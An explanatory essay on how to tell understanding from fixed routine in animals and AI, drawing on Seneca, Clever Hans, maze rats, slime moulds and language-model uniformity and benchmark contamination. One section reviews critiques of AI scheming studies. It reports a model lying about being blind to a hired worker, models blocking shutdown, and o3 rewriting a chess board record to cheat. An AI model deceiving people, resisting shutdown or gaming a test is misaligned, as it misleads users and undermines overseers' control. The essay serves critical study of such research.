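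About four centuries after Aristotle, the Roman philosopher Seneca, in *On Instinct in Animals*, gave the argument from sameness its classic form. He claims that all spiders' webs are equally fine and all the cells of a honeycomb have the same shape because the skill is "born, not taught", whereas teaching produces uneven results. He adds that chicks fear cats but not dogs before either has harmed them, and that hens run from a hawk but not from the much bigger peacock or goose. Their fear doesn't grow with age, as it would if they had learned it from bad experiences.

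This is a good case for an inborn skill, although Seneca exaggerates the sameness. Japyassú and Laland report that spiders alter their webs after earlier catches, so webs that look alike may differ when measured. Taught skills can also be uniform. Nearly all adults who can read English read the word "cat" aloud in the same way, though they all had to learn this from someone.

Seneca imagines an objector who asks how a newborn animal could understand what will harm it. Seneca answers that it plainly does understand, because it already does everything that an animal with understanding would do. But if understanding would make no difference to what the animal does, its behaviour is equally probable with and without understanding. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the behaviour is no evidence either way. A sceptic could start from the same premise and conclude, just as wrongly, that the animal understands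 nothing.

(Seneca doesn't mean much by "understanding" here. He says that a child can't define a living creature but feels that it is one, and that animals have a similarly dim sense of themselves. This is less than grasping why an action works.)

Aquinas discusses animals in an article of his *Summa Theologiae* called *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?* His hardest case is a hound that follows a stag to a place where three roads lead on. It sniffs at the first road and the second, finds no scent, and sets off down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies straight at its target as though guided by reason, but the reason is the archer's. Clocks likewise get their order from their makers (Descartes later used clocks in the same way), and he thinks animals get theirs from God. As confirmation, he says that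 all animals of one nature always act alike. Choosing requires more than one option, and he thinks an animal's appetite pulls it towards only one, as fire can only rise.

The arrow shows that behaviour can be orderly because someone else made it so, as with the alarm clock, but it doesn't show that this is true of the hound. If the wind blows an arrow off course, the arrow misses, whereas the hound's next move depends on what it finds at each road. The fact that hounds all behave alike doesn't support Aquinas either. If the stag has taken one of three roads and two have no scent, elimination gives only one answer, so hounds that did reason would all take the third road.

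### Knowing something too well to think about it

In *Life and Habit* (1878), the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that unconscious, unhesitating action is a sign of very thorough knowledge. A practised pianist knows a piece so well that she can play thousands of notes while thinking about something else, and she may stumble if she starts attending to her fingers. Butler pointed out that we are most conscious of recent human acquisitions such as speech, less conscious of breathing and swallowing, which are much older, and hardly conscious at all of digestion, which is older still. He reasoned that a newly hatched chick must also have had practice, because it pecks without hesitating. As it has had no time to practise since hatching, he supposed that it had done so in the persons of its ancestors and inherited their memories.

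The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann had taken a related view in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869). He defined instinct as purposive action without consciousness of the purpose, and attributed the purpose to an unconscious mind that never hesitates or errs. He saw the certainty of instinct as a sign of something better than ordinary thinking.

We don't need either theory to explain the chick's prompt pecking. If chicks that pecked promptly survived more often, their descendants would peck promptly even if no ancestor remembered anything or passed a memory down. Butler's conclusion also uses the word "knowledge" very broadly. If a stomach knows how to digest, we could say that a spider knows how to build a web whether it is more like the pianist or the stomach.

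But Butler was right about the pianist, who is a counterexample to the view that unhesitating action shows a lack of understanding. Chess provides another. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe asking Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The adding took nearly all his attention, yet he held his own against a slightly weaker master. This informal demonstration with one player can't rule out that Kaplan made rapid comparisons without being aware of them. Still, it is hard to believe he was consciously working through the consequences of each move.

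Kaplan may well have chosen his moves by a fixed procedure he had learned, but he still understood chess. Given more time, he could have explained why a move was good or found a different plan in a strange position. People still understand something when they aren't using that understanding, just as someone who knows French still knows it while asleep. A lack of hesitation is therefore, at best, evidence about how someone produced a particular action, and we can infer little from it about what else that person could do.

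### What each observation is worth

The old argument relies on three observations: different individuals do the same thing, each acts without hesitation, and an individual does the same thing even when its circumstances change. Each observation has its own likelihood ratio.

*Sameness across individuals* depends on how many good solutions there are. Suppose ten people all answer 12 when asked for 7 + 5. Nearly everyone who understands addition would say 12, and so would nearly everyone who had only memorised the answer, so the agreement favours neither explanation.

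Suppose ten spiders in similar places all build webs of the same design, although three other designs would catch just as many flies. If each spider worked out its own design and had no reason to prefer one of the four, the probability that all ten would match is (1/4)⁹, or 1 in 262,144. If they had all inherited the same routine, that probability might be 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then about 236,000 to 1 in favour of the routine.

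That figure assumes that the designs are equally good and that the spiders choose independently. If one design were clearly better, and a spider working things out would choose it 95% of the time, then all ten would build it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The ratio would drop to 0.9 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5. A biologist who reports that all webs are alike should therefore also say whether a sensible spider could have built a different one.

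Even a very high ratio only favours a common source over separate invention, and that source need not be an inborn routine. Drivers in Britain keep to the left, although the right would work just as well. Their common source is a law that they know about, and most of them understand the reason for it. The case for an inborn routine in spiders also needs the fact that spiderlings build good webs without being taught. Even then, a spider might inherit its basic design and still be able to adjust the web to the site.

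*Absence of hesitation* is a weaker clue, because its value depends on the rival explanation. Say that an individual running a fixed procedure starts without a pause 95% of the time. A beginner who has to think the task through might do so only 20% of the time, which gives a ratio of nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the procedure. An expert who understands the task might do so 90% of the time, and then the ratio is barely above 1. Machines weaken the clue further. A chess program can compare millions of positions before its opponent has noticed a delay, and a program that merely fetches a stored page can keep its user waiting. (Some experimenters use hesitation in a more careful way, by looking at what an animal does during the pause.)

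*Sameness when circumstances change* is usually the most informative, if the change gives someone with understanding a reason to act differently. Suppose a man walks to the station every morning for the 8:05 train. If he sets off as usual on a day when a strike has stopped the trains, it looks as though he is acting out of habit rather than going to catch the train. Someone acting out of habit might go anyway with probability 0.9, and someone thinking about the train with probability 0.2, which gives a ratio of 4.5 to 1 in favour of habit. If he stays at home instead, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8 to 1, in favour of thinking about the train.

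But he may not have heard about the strike. If that is likely, even a man who was thinking about the train might set off with probability 0.7, and the ratio in favour of habit falls to about 1.3. The change also has to matter. Writing 7 + 5 in green ink changes the circumstances, but it shouldn't change the answer of anyone who understands addition. The digger wasp became famous because some of its behaviour stayed the same after a change that did seem to matter.

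All these probabilities are invented, but they show that a report of uniform, unhesitating behaviour can't count for much unless it includes whether there was anything else worth doing.

### Slime moulds and bacteria that respond ahead of time

Responses that suit a coming event don't even require a nervous system. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a plasmodium, a crawling single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues exposed plasmodia to three spells of unfavourable conditions at regular intervals. A magazine report on the experiment, *#71* (Barone, 2008), describes the spells as cold, dry air for the first ten minutes of each hour. The slime moulds slowed down during each spell. The researchers then kept conditions favourable, but many of the slime moulds slowed down again at about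 the time a fourth spell was due.

The slowing faded when the cold spells stopped, but a single later spell could bring it back with the same timing. So the slime moulds were responding to more than current conditions, and the timing must have come from their own recent past, because the experimenters had made up the hourly rhythm.

One plausible explanation involves no picture of the future. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, describes the plasmodium as a connected mass of tiny units that expand and contract rhythmically and pull their neighbours into step. BioEd Online reports calculations by the experimenters in which a group of chemical oscillators with many different natural rhythms picks up any regular beat. Playground swings with ropes of different lengths behave similarly. Regular pushes build up the motion of the swings whose natural rhythm fits,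 and these keep time for a while after the pushing stops. The calculations also reproduce how the response fades and how a single later pulse revives it.

*Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* reports a related result in a different single-celled organism. The cells slowed down in anticipation of the next exposure to blue light, which they avoid.

Bacteria can respond to a change before it happens, without any individual having learned the pattern. When a mammal swallows the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium first gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) found that warming alone changed the activity of its genes in much the same way as a shortage of oxygen, even while oxygen was still plentiful. They then grew the bacteria in an artificial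 environment where warmth came with more oxygen instead of less. In fewer than 100 generations, the link between the two responses had largely disappeared.

Amir Mitchell and colleagues found a similar link between two sugars in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009). As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it meets lactose before maltose. Lactose switched on some of the genes for using maltose, but maltose didn't switch on the genes for using lactose. A general response to sugar would have worked in both directions. Bacteria whose ancestors had lived on lactose for about 500 generations, without any maltose to follow, no longer switched on the maltose genes in response to lactose.

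In both studies the bacteria showed anticipation, because they prepared for what usually came next. But an individual bacterium kept preparing when the second event no longer followed, and only its distant descendants stopped. Behaviour that stays the same when circumstances change is good evidence for a fixed response. The experience that Butler attributed to the chick's ancestors is real enough in this case, but the lineage inherited a useful arrangement of genes, and no bacterium had to remember anything.

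The slime mould's response is more flexible, since it picks up a new rhythm within hours. But slowing down is its usual response to cold, and here it responded the same way without the cold. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it compared slowing down with some other way of coping.

### A thousand copies of one model

Sameness across individuals is easy to misread in language models, because it isn't obvious what counts as an individual. When a thousand people ask the same chatbot a question at once, the company's computers may run many copies of the model, but all of them use the same adjustable numbers. Agreement among the copies therefore adds almost no evidence beyond one copy's answer. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated this kind of mistake with a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that a story in it is true.

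Counting identical answers from copies of one system as separate evidence can greatly overstate the case for understanding. Suppose one correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of understanding over a particular rival explanation. Ten correct answers from systems with nothing in common would favour understanding by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, but ten identical answers from copies of one system still favour it by only 3 to 1.

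Variety between answers can be just as misleading, because anyone running the model can raise or lower it with a setting called *temperature*, written *T*. Before picking a token, the software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/*T*, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has to name a tree and gives "oak" a probability of 0.6, "maple" 0.3 and "pine" 0.1.

- At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they are.
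- At *T* = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
- At *T* = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.
- At *T* = 0 the software always picks "oak".

The model's adjustable numbers are the same at every *T*, so its information about trees does not change. Yet at *T* = 0 it behaves with the perfect regularity that Seneca admired in spiders, while at *T* = 2 it seems to hesitate between options.

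An outside observer can't always control a model's temperature setting. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 language models the same short questions, then asked them again with the temperature set to 0. Answers became more uniform for only 58 of the models. The other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, varied as much as before, presumably because the companies serving them ignored the setting. Anyone who reports that a model answers consistently should first check whether the setting had any effect.

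### How alike different models are

Agreement between models from different companies should be better evidence, since the companies train them separately. How much better depends on how independent the models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at mistakes. Two models will agree whenever both are right, as everyone does on 7 + 5, so their agreement on correct answers reveals little about what they have in common. Agreement on wrong answers reveals more, because wrong answers have more room to differ.

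One of their collections covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

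Models may share more errors than random choice would produce partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people independently take the same shortcut and say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. That explanation is hard to believe for the most extreme pair that Kim and colleagues found, a Google model and one from the company Writer. The two were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. This suggests a common source, though neither company has publicly described one.

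These correlations matter when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked as correct the mistakes it would have made too.

Open-ended requests allow even more varied answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and scored the similarity of pairs of responses, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses about time seemed to form two groups,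 one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with randomly paired responses, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Two descriptions of phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, even if they contain quite different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

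That accounts for much of the effect but not all of it, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model sort 750 new metaphors about time, from 15 models, by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The weaver came fourth, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it made the models look more alike than most topics would have. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but leave open whether there is one. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

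Parikh's census asks models for a single word and counts exact matches, so it doesn't need embeddings. It covers 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", and has eight answers from each model to nearly all of them. For 28 of the questions, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with older studies in which people listed members of a category. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, and 36% of people's first answers. The models were more uniform than people in 18 of the 20 categories.

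| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The comparison is rough. The people were American students in about 2004, which explains their choice of country, and they were listing as many examples as they could, while each model had to give only one. But these differences alone are hard to accept as an explanation for so large a gap. If we count only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full data on people, the top answer still took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's.

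This case is more like the ten spiders than 7 + 5. "Name a tree" has hundreds of correct answers, and systems that chose independently, without a shared preference, would give many different ones. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of a common source.

Parikh also found that switching on a model's intermediate reasoning text usually made its answers more conventional, which contradicts the old assumption that thinking produces variety. This happened in 22 of the 25 models he could compare with and without the text. On average, their answers became about one and a half times as probable, judging by what the other models said. Reasoning text may or may not amount to deliberation, but a judge can't treat uniform answers as a sign that a model skipped deliberation.

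### Where the sameness comes from

The most obvious common source is training. Next-token training produces a *base model*, which is then trained further on instructions and good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether fine-tuning creates the sameness or only brings it out. They fine-tuned a base model from Meta on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they later asked about or used the comparisons they were looking for. The model still compared time to a river more often than to anything else.

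Fortier and colleagues then added one new metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used a comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison's share of responses rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When the metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies preferences from the first stage of training and doesn't introduce new ones. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times.

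Parikh's results suggest that both pretraining and fine-tuning affect which answers models favour. Among about six popular answers in each category, the base models he examined already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But one base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, then picked it in 27 of 198 after fine-tuning. The tendency to name oaks may therefore come from the pretraining text, while the tendency to pick "serendipity" seems to have come later, at least in that model.

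As with the spiders, tracing uniform behaviour to a common source doesn't show what a system can do when it has reason to act differently. A model that answers "oak" every time may have plenty of information about maples, but the question gives it no reason to mention them. Parikh also asked an earlier panel of 44 models to name an *unusual* fruit. They gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary question, so the changed request did affect their answers. But 44% of the answers were durian, and a learned association between "unusual fruit" and "durian" would be enough to produce those.

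## Ruling out hidden cues and remembered answers

A correct answer is good evidence of an ability only if the system couldn't easily have got it some other way. A pupil who gets full marks in a spelling test may be good at spelling, or may have copied from the word list on the teacher's desk. The visible list is a *cue*, information in the test that gives away the answer even to someone without the ability. The pupil may also have memorised the list beforehand. Repeating the test with the same list in the same room wouldn't help the teacher decide between these explanations, so she has to hide the list or change the words.

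### The horse that seemed to add

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed able to read, add, work out dates and name musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was sincere, and a group of experts found no sign of trickery. Hans also answered questions from other people, which made secret signals from von Osten seem unlikely.

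Pfungst (1907), in *Clever Hans*, describes how he began his search for the explanation by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed Hans cards with numbers on them that no one else present could see. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so a tired or bad-tempered horse would have done badly in both.

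| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

A horse that could read and add would have done about equally well in both columns, so Hans must have been getting his answers from the questioner. Even this control could fail if someone else nearby knew the answer. When the questioner didn't know which day of the week certain dates fell on, Hans still got 4 out of 14 right, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers. When Pfungst chose dates too distant for the keeper to work out, Hans failed.

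Pfungst then blocked the horse's view. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. Pfungst separately counted another 11 trials in which he wasn't sure whether Hans had managed to peep. With an earlier, smaller pair, Hans had been right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, but in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Counting the doubtful trials as blocked, as von Osten did, would have suggested that Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner.

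The test with blinders showed that Hans needed to see something, but not what it was. Pfungst watched von Osten and noticed that he leaned forward a little after asking a question, then jerked his head up very slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it.

Finally, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. If he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans began to tap. If he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. The blinders might have disturbed the horse for some other reason, but that couldn't explain why he tapped whatever number Pfungst chose.

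The cue also explained behaviour that had looked like thinking. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number because von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers. Sometimes Hans started an extra tap and then drew back his hoof because the questioner had raised his head a moment late, though it looked as if Hans had caught his own mistake.

### The rats and the floor

An apparatus can contain cues to the right answer even if the experimenter gives none. In the 1920s, John Shepard, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, built a maze out of units that were all the same shape. Rats had to turn left at most junctions but right at one. They turned right in the correct place even when they started partway along. A rat that had only learned a series of movements would have gone wrong, so Shepard's rats must have detected something different about that junction.

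Curtis (1936), in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*, recounts how Shepard looked for the difference. He raised the walls, turned off the lights, shuffled the wall panels, wiped the floor and changed its slope with building jacks. Apart from a few hesitant runs in the dark, the rats carried on as before. Then he swapped the piece of floor just before the exceptional junction with the matching piece from one unit earlier. The rats became confused, and many turned right one junction too soon.

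Curtis, who worked under Shepard, then compared different floors. He started the rats two, three or four units before the exceptional junction, so that they couldn't rely on a fixed series of turns. He estimated that rats with no way to tell the units apart could get about a third of their runs right. On smooth concrete, seven rats averaged 87% correct runs, excluding an eighth rat that never learned the maze. The average was 81% on sand covered with rubber sheeting, 53% on nine inches of bare sand and 46% on a suspended wire screen. The groups were small and Curtis didn't use the same rats throughout, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But on every floor, some rats did better than chance.

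Most people who have heard of this research know it from the physicist Richard Feynman's speech *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). Feynman described how a "Mr Young" tried to train rats in a corridor to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats instead kept going to the door where they had last found food. Mr Young ruled out the look of the doors, the smell of the food and the lights in the laboratory as cues, then discovered that the rats were recognising the door by the sound of the floor. When he put the corridor on sand, they could no longer tell the doors apart.

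Nobody has found a Young who did this experiment. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces the anecdote to Curtis and Shepard, which is probably right, though there is no direct proof. The record supports Feynman's main point, that rats were using a cue in the floor experimenters had overlooked, but not his neat ending. Shepard suspected that the cue was sound, but Curtis wrote that his own results neither supported nor contradicted this. Sand made the cue harder to use but didn't get rid of it.

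Curtis himself had once thought that sand was enough. In an earlier study he covered the sand with oilcloth, and his rats ran through a memorised pattern of turns wherever he put them down, apparently without using the floor as a cue. When he later made such patterns unreliable by varying the starting point, rats on a similar floor learned to use it. An animal may ignore a cue only because it can rely on something easier, so a cue that makes no difference in one experiment may still matter in another.

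### Nim's sentences

In the 1960s and 1970s, several American researchers tried to teach language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how a chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs in her first few years of training. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been inventing a name for it, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and then "bird" because she saw a bird. The anecdote can't show which explanation is right, and only a record of everything she signed could show how often her combinations made sense.

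In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), the Columbia University psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs made by his chimpanzee, Nim. Although some signs tended to come in a particular position, which looked like the beginnings of grammar, videotapes showed that Nim's teachers had prompted most of his signing with what they had just signed themselves. His longer combinations added little information. One contained 16 signs but only five different ones (give, orange, me, eat and you), in no sensible order. An animal would do the same if it had merely learned that more signing brought the orange sooner.

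Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's teachers with the people who questioned Hans. The comparison is fair, but they describe Hans's cue as an exhalation of breath. Pfungst tested this by holding his breath and by breathing on the horse, and neither made any difference.

Terrace's analysis casts doubt on whether apes can form sentences, but not on whether they can learn individual signs. Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who raised Washoe, had tested her vocabulary using pictures that the person recording her signs couldn't see. She named most of them correctly, so that person can't have been giving her the answers. Nim may also have been more capable than he appeared in the recorded lessons. Critics objected that he had dozens of teachers and that they drilled him in a bare room, and later researchers found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation. That doesn't show that he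 could use grammar, though.

### Claims that AI systems scheme

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use the ape research as a warning to people who study "scheming" in AI. They define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", which means goals that conflict with what people want. They think the possibility that AI systems scheme is serious enough to need better evidence than the studies they reviewed, which they criticise for much the same reasons as the ape research.

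In one widely repeated anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind when the worker asked questions. People retelling it usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't use the web. The full exchange isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much more help the model had.

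Other studies lack a control that would distinguish scheming from more ordinary behaviour. In one, researchers instructed models to answer questions wrongly if a correct answer might be dangerous, and the models did so. A model that strategically hides its abilities would do this, but so would a model that follows instructions. In another kind of study, a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish some maths problems and to allow itself to be shut down, and sometimes blocks the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict on a harmless subject. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as often over dessert as over shutdown, then blocking the shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to keep running.

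They also object to wording that goes beyond the results. One paper's title claims that language models often know when researchers are testing them. The models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but this doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't show that a network knows whether its own computer is indoors.

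Some findings would hold up under better controls. In a study of models playing against a strong chess program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as cheating, although these could have been bad moves. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was an attempt to cheat.

How much a missing control matters also depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model never breaks a certain rule, one genuine violation refutes the claim without a comparison group. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in a staged scenario to an actor playing a gangster, because we learn little about the actor from the performance. The comparison is a good objection to inferring that the model has lasting goals of its own. It is less reassuring about what the model might do, because a threat that an actor sent in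 character from a real email account would still reach its victim.

### Labels in the corner of the picture

Programs that classify images can also pick up cues that their designers never noticed. According to *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, there are well-documented cases of this, but the often-told story about tanks is essentially a legend. In that story, a neural network seemed to recognise tanks but was responding to the weather in the photographs.

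In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that was good at recognising photographs of horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its collection had a line of text in the corner naming their source. Like Pfungst, the researchers removed the cue and then produced it on purpose. The program no longer classified one of these photographs as a horse when they removed the text, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when they added the text.

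The background of a photograph can also be a hidden cue. Sara Beery and colleagues, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), showed that an image program could identify cows in ordinary pastures but miss them on a beach. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a program can do well on a large collection of these photographs without learning much about cows.

Hidden cues could do harm in medicine. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital and 1% of those from another. A network tested on X-rays from both could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital, which would not help a doctor decide which of her own patients are ill.

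### Questions the model has already seen

A language model may answer a test question correctly without a hidden cue because its training text included the answer. Researchers call this *contamination*. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because much of the training text comes from the web, where people publish test questions and discuss the answers. Developers can search the training text for copies of the questions, but a simple search misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search the text at all, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

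One method is to use questions written after the model's training ended. In 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent easy ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, and the recent ones may have been somewhat harder, but such a large difference is hard to explain without memory. Once new questions are on the web, however, the next model may learn them.

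Another method is to write fresh questions that resemble the published ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues produced more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular published set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. The models whose scores fell most tended to assign a higher probability to the wording of the published problems, as we would expect if their training data had included it.

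Test-makers can also keep their questions private. This protects the answers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The protection is also incomplete, because testing a company's model over the internet requires sending the questions to the company's computers.

Contamination has affected even a leading test of programming. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems from real software projects, and automated tests check the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and in September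 Epoch rated it "Flawed".

Familiar problems make a model look better than it is, and faulty tests make it look worse, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and they can even combine. Suppose an automated test accepts a fix only if it uses a particular name that the problem never mentions. A good programmer would probably fail, but a model that remembered the original fix would pass, so a pass would be better evidence of memory than of skill.

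### What a gap between two scores means

Suppose a model gets 90% right on 200 published arithmetic problems, but only 72% right when someone changes the names and numbers in them. That gap of 18 percentage points is almost certainly not luck, though it easily could be if there were only 20 problems.

It would be natural to conclude that the model had memorised 18% of the published answers. But it may also have memorised answers to problems that it could have solved anyway, and these add nothing to its score. Let *m* be the share of answers that it has memorised. If it always gets those right and solves 72% of the rest, then

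*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.72 = 0.90

This gives *m* = 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about 64%. So the model may have memorised nearly two-thirds of the answers and still be able to solve most new problems of the same kind. The gap measures how much memorisation raised the score, not how many answers the model memorised.

This calculation assumes that the altered problems are no harder than the originals. Replacing 7 and 12 with 4,738 and 6,195, for example, would make a problem harder. The judge could check for this by giving both versions to a model whose training ended before the originals came out. Suppose that model gets 70% on the originals and 60% on the altered ones. If the added difficulty lowered both models' scores by the same 10 points, the first model would have got about 82% on the originals without memorised answers. Memory then accounts for only 8 points of the gap, and *m* falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.18,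 or about 44%.

Some changes to a problem test a different ability. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems, for example that some of the fruit picked was smaller than average. Some models subtracted the small fruit, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This was a weakness in the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that they had memorised the original answers, because irrelevant remarks distract people too.

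If there were no gap, the judge could conclude that memorised answers weren't inflating the published score much. The model might still have memorised a method and be applying it to the new numbers. Pupils learn a lot of arithmetic this way, and being able to apply a method to new numbers is a real ability. But changing the numbers can't show whether the model knows why the method works. Testing that requires problems that the method doesn't fit.

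### When using a cue is still a real ability

Hans couldn't add, but from three and a half metres away he could see head movements that careful observers had missed. Shepard's rats could recognise a place from differences in the floor that no person could detect. In both cases, finding the cue disproved one claim and revealed a different ability.

Whether a cue undermines a claim depends partly on whether the cue will be there when someone needs the ability. A birdwatcher can fairly identify a chiffchaff by its song, because chiffchaffs sing in other woods too, but reading the labels on stuffed birds in a museum won't help anyone identify birds outdoors. A shadow on a lung is a useful sign of pneumonia in any hospital, but a mark that identifies the hospital is useful only if the test is badly designed.

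A cue can also be reliable in most settings but not all. Voudouris and colleagues note that image networks mostly rely on superficial features such as textures, and that changes too small for people to notice can ruin the networks' accuracy. This is good evidence that the networks don't recognise objects as people do. But most cats have fur, so a network that relies on fur texture may still be very good at finding cats in holiday photographs, though it would probably miss a bronze statue of a cat.

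## Changing the situation to see whether behaviour adjusts

A rail strike can reveal whether a man walks to the station out of habit or to catch a train. Experimenters create similar situations deliberately. They change the situation so that a routine no longer achieves its usual result, then see whether the animal or machine continues it. If the man stays at home, he may have pictured an empty platform, or he may just have followed the rule "stay in when there's a strike". Behaviour that adjusts must be responding to relevant information, but we still have to ask what the system does with that information.

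### The wasp that checked her burrow forty times

The most famous experiment of this kind involves a digger wasp called *Sphex*. When she brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance, goes inside alone for a moment, comes out and drags the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She came out, brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He wrote that he repeated this forty times with one wasp and that she never pulled the cricket straight in.

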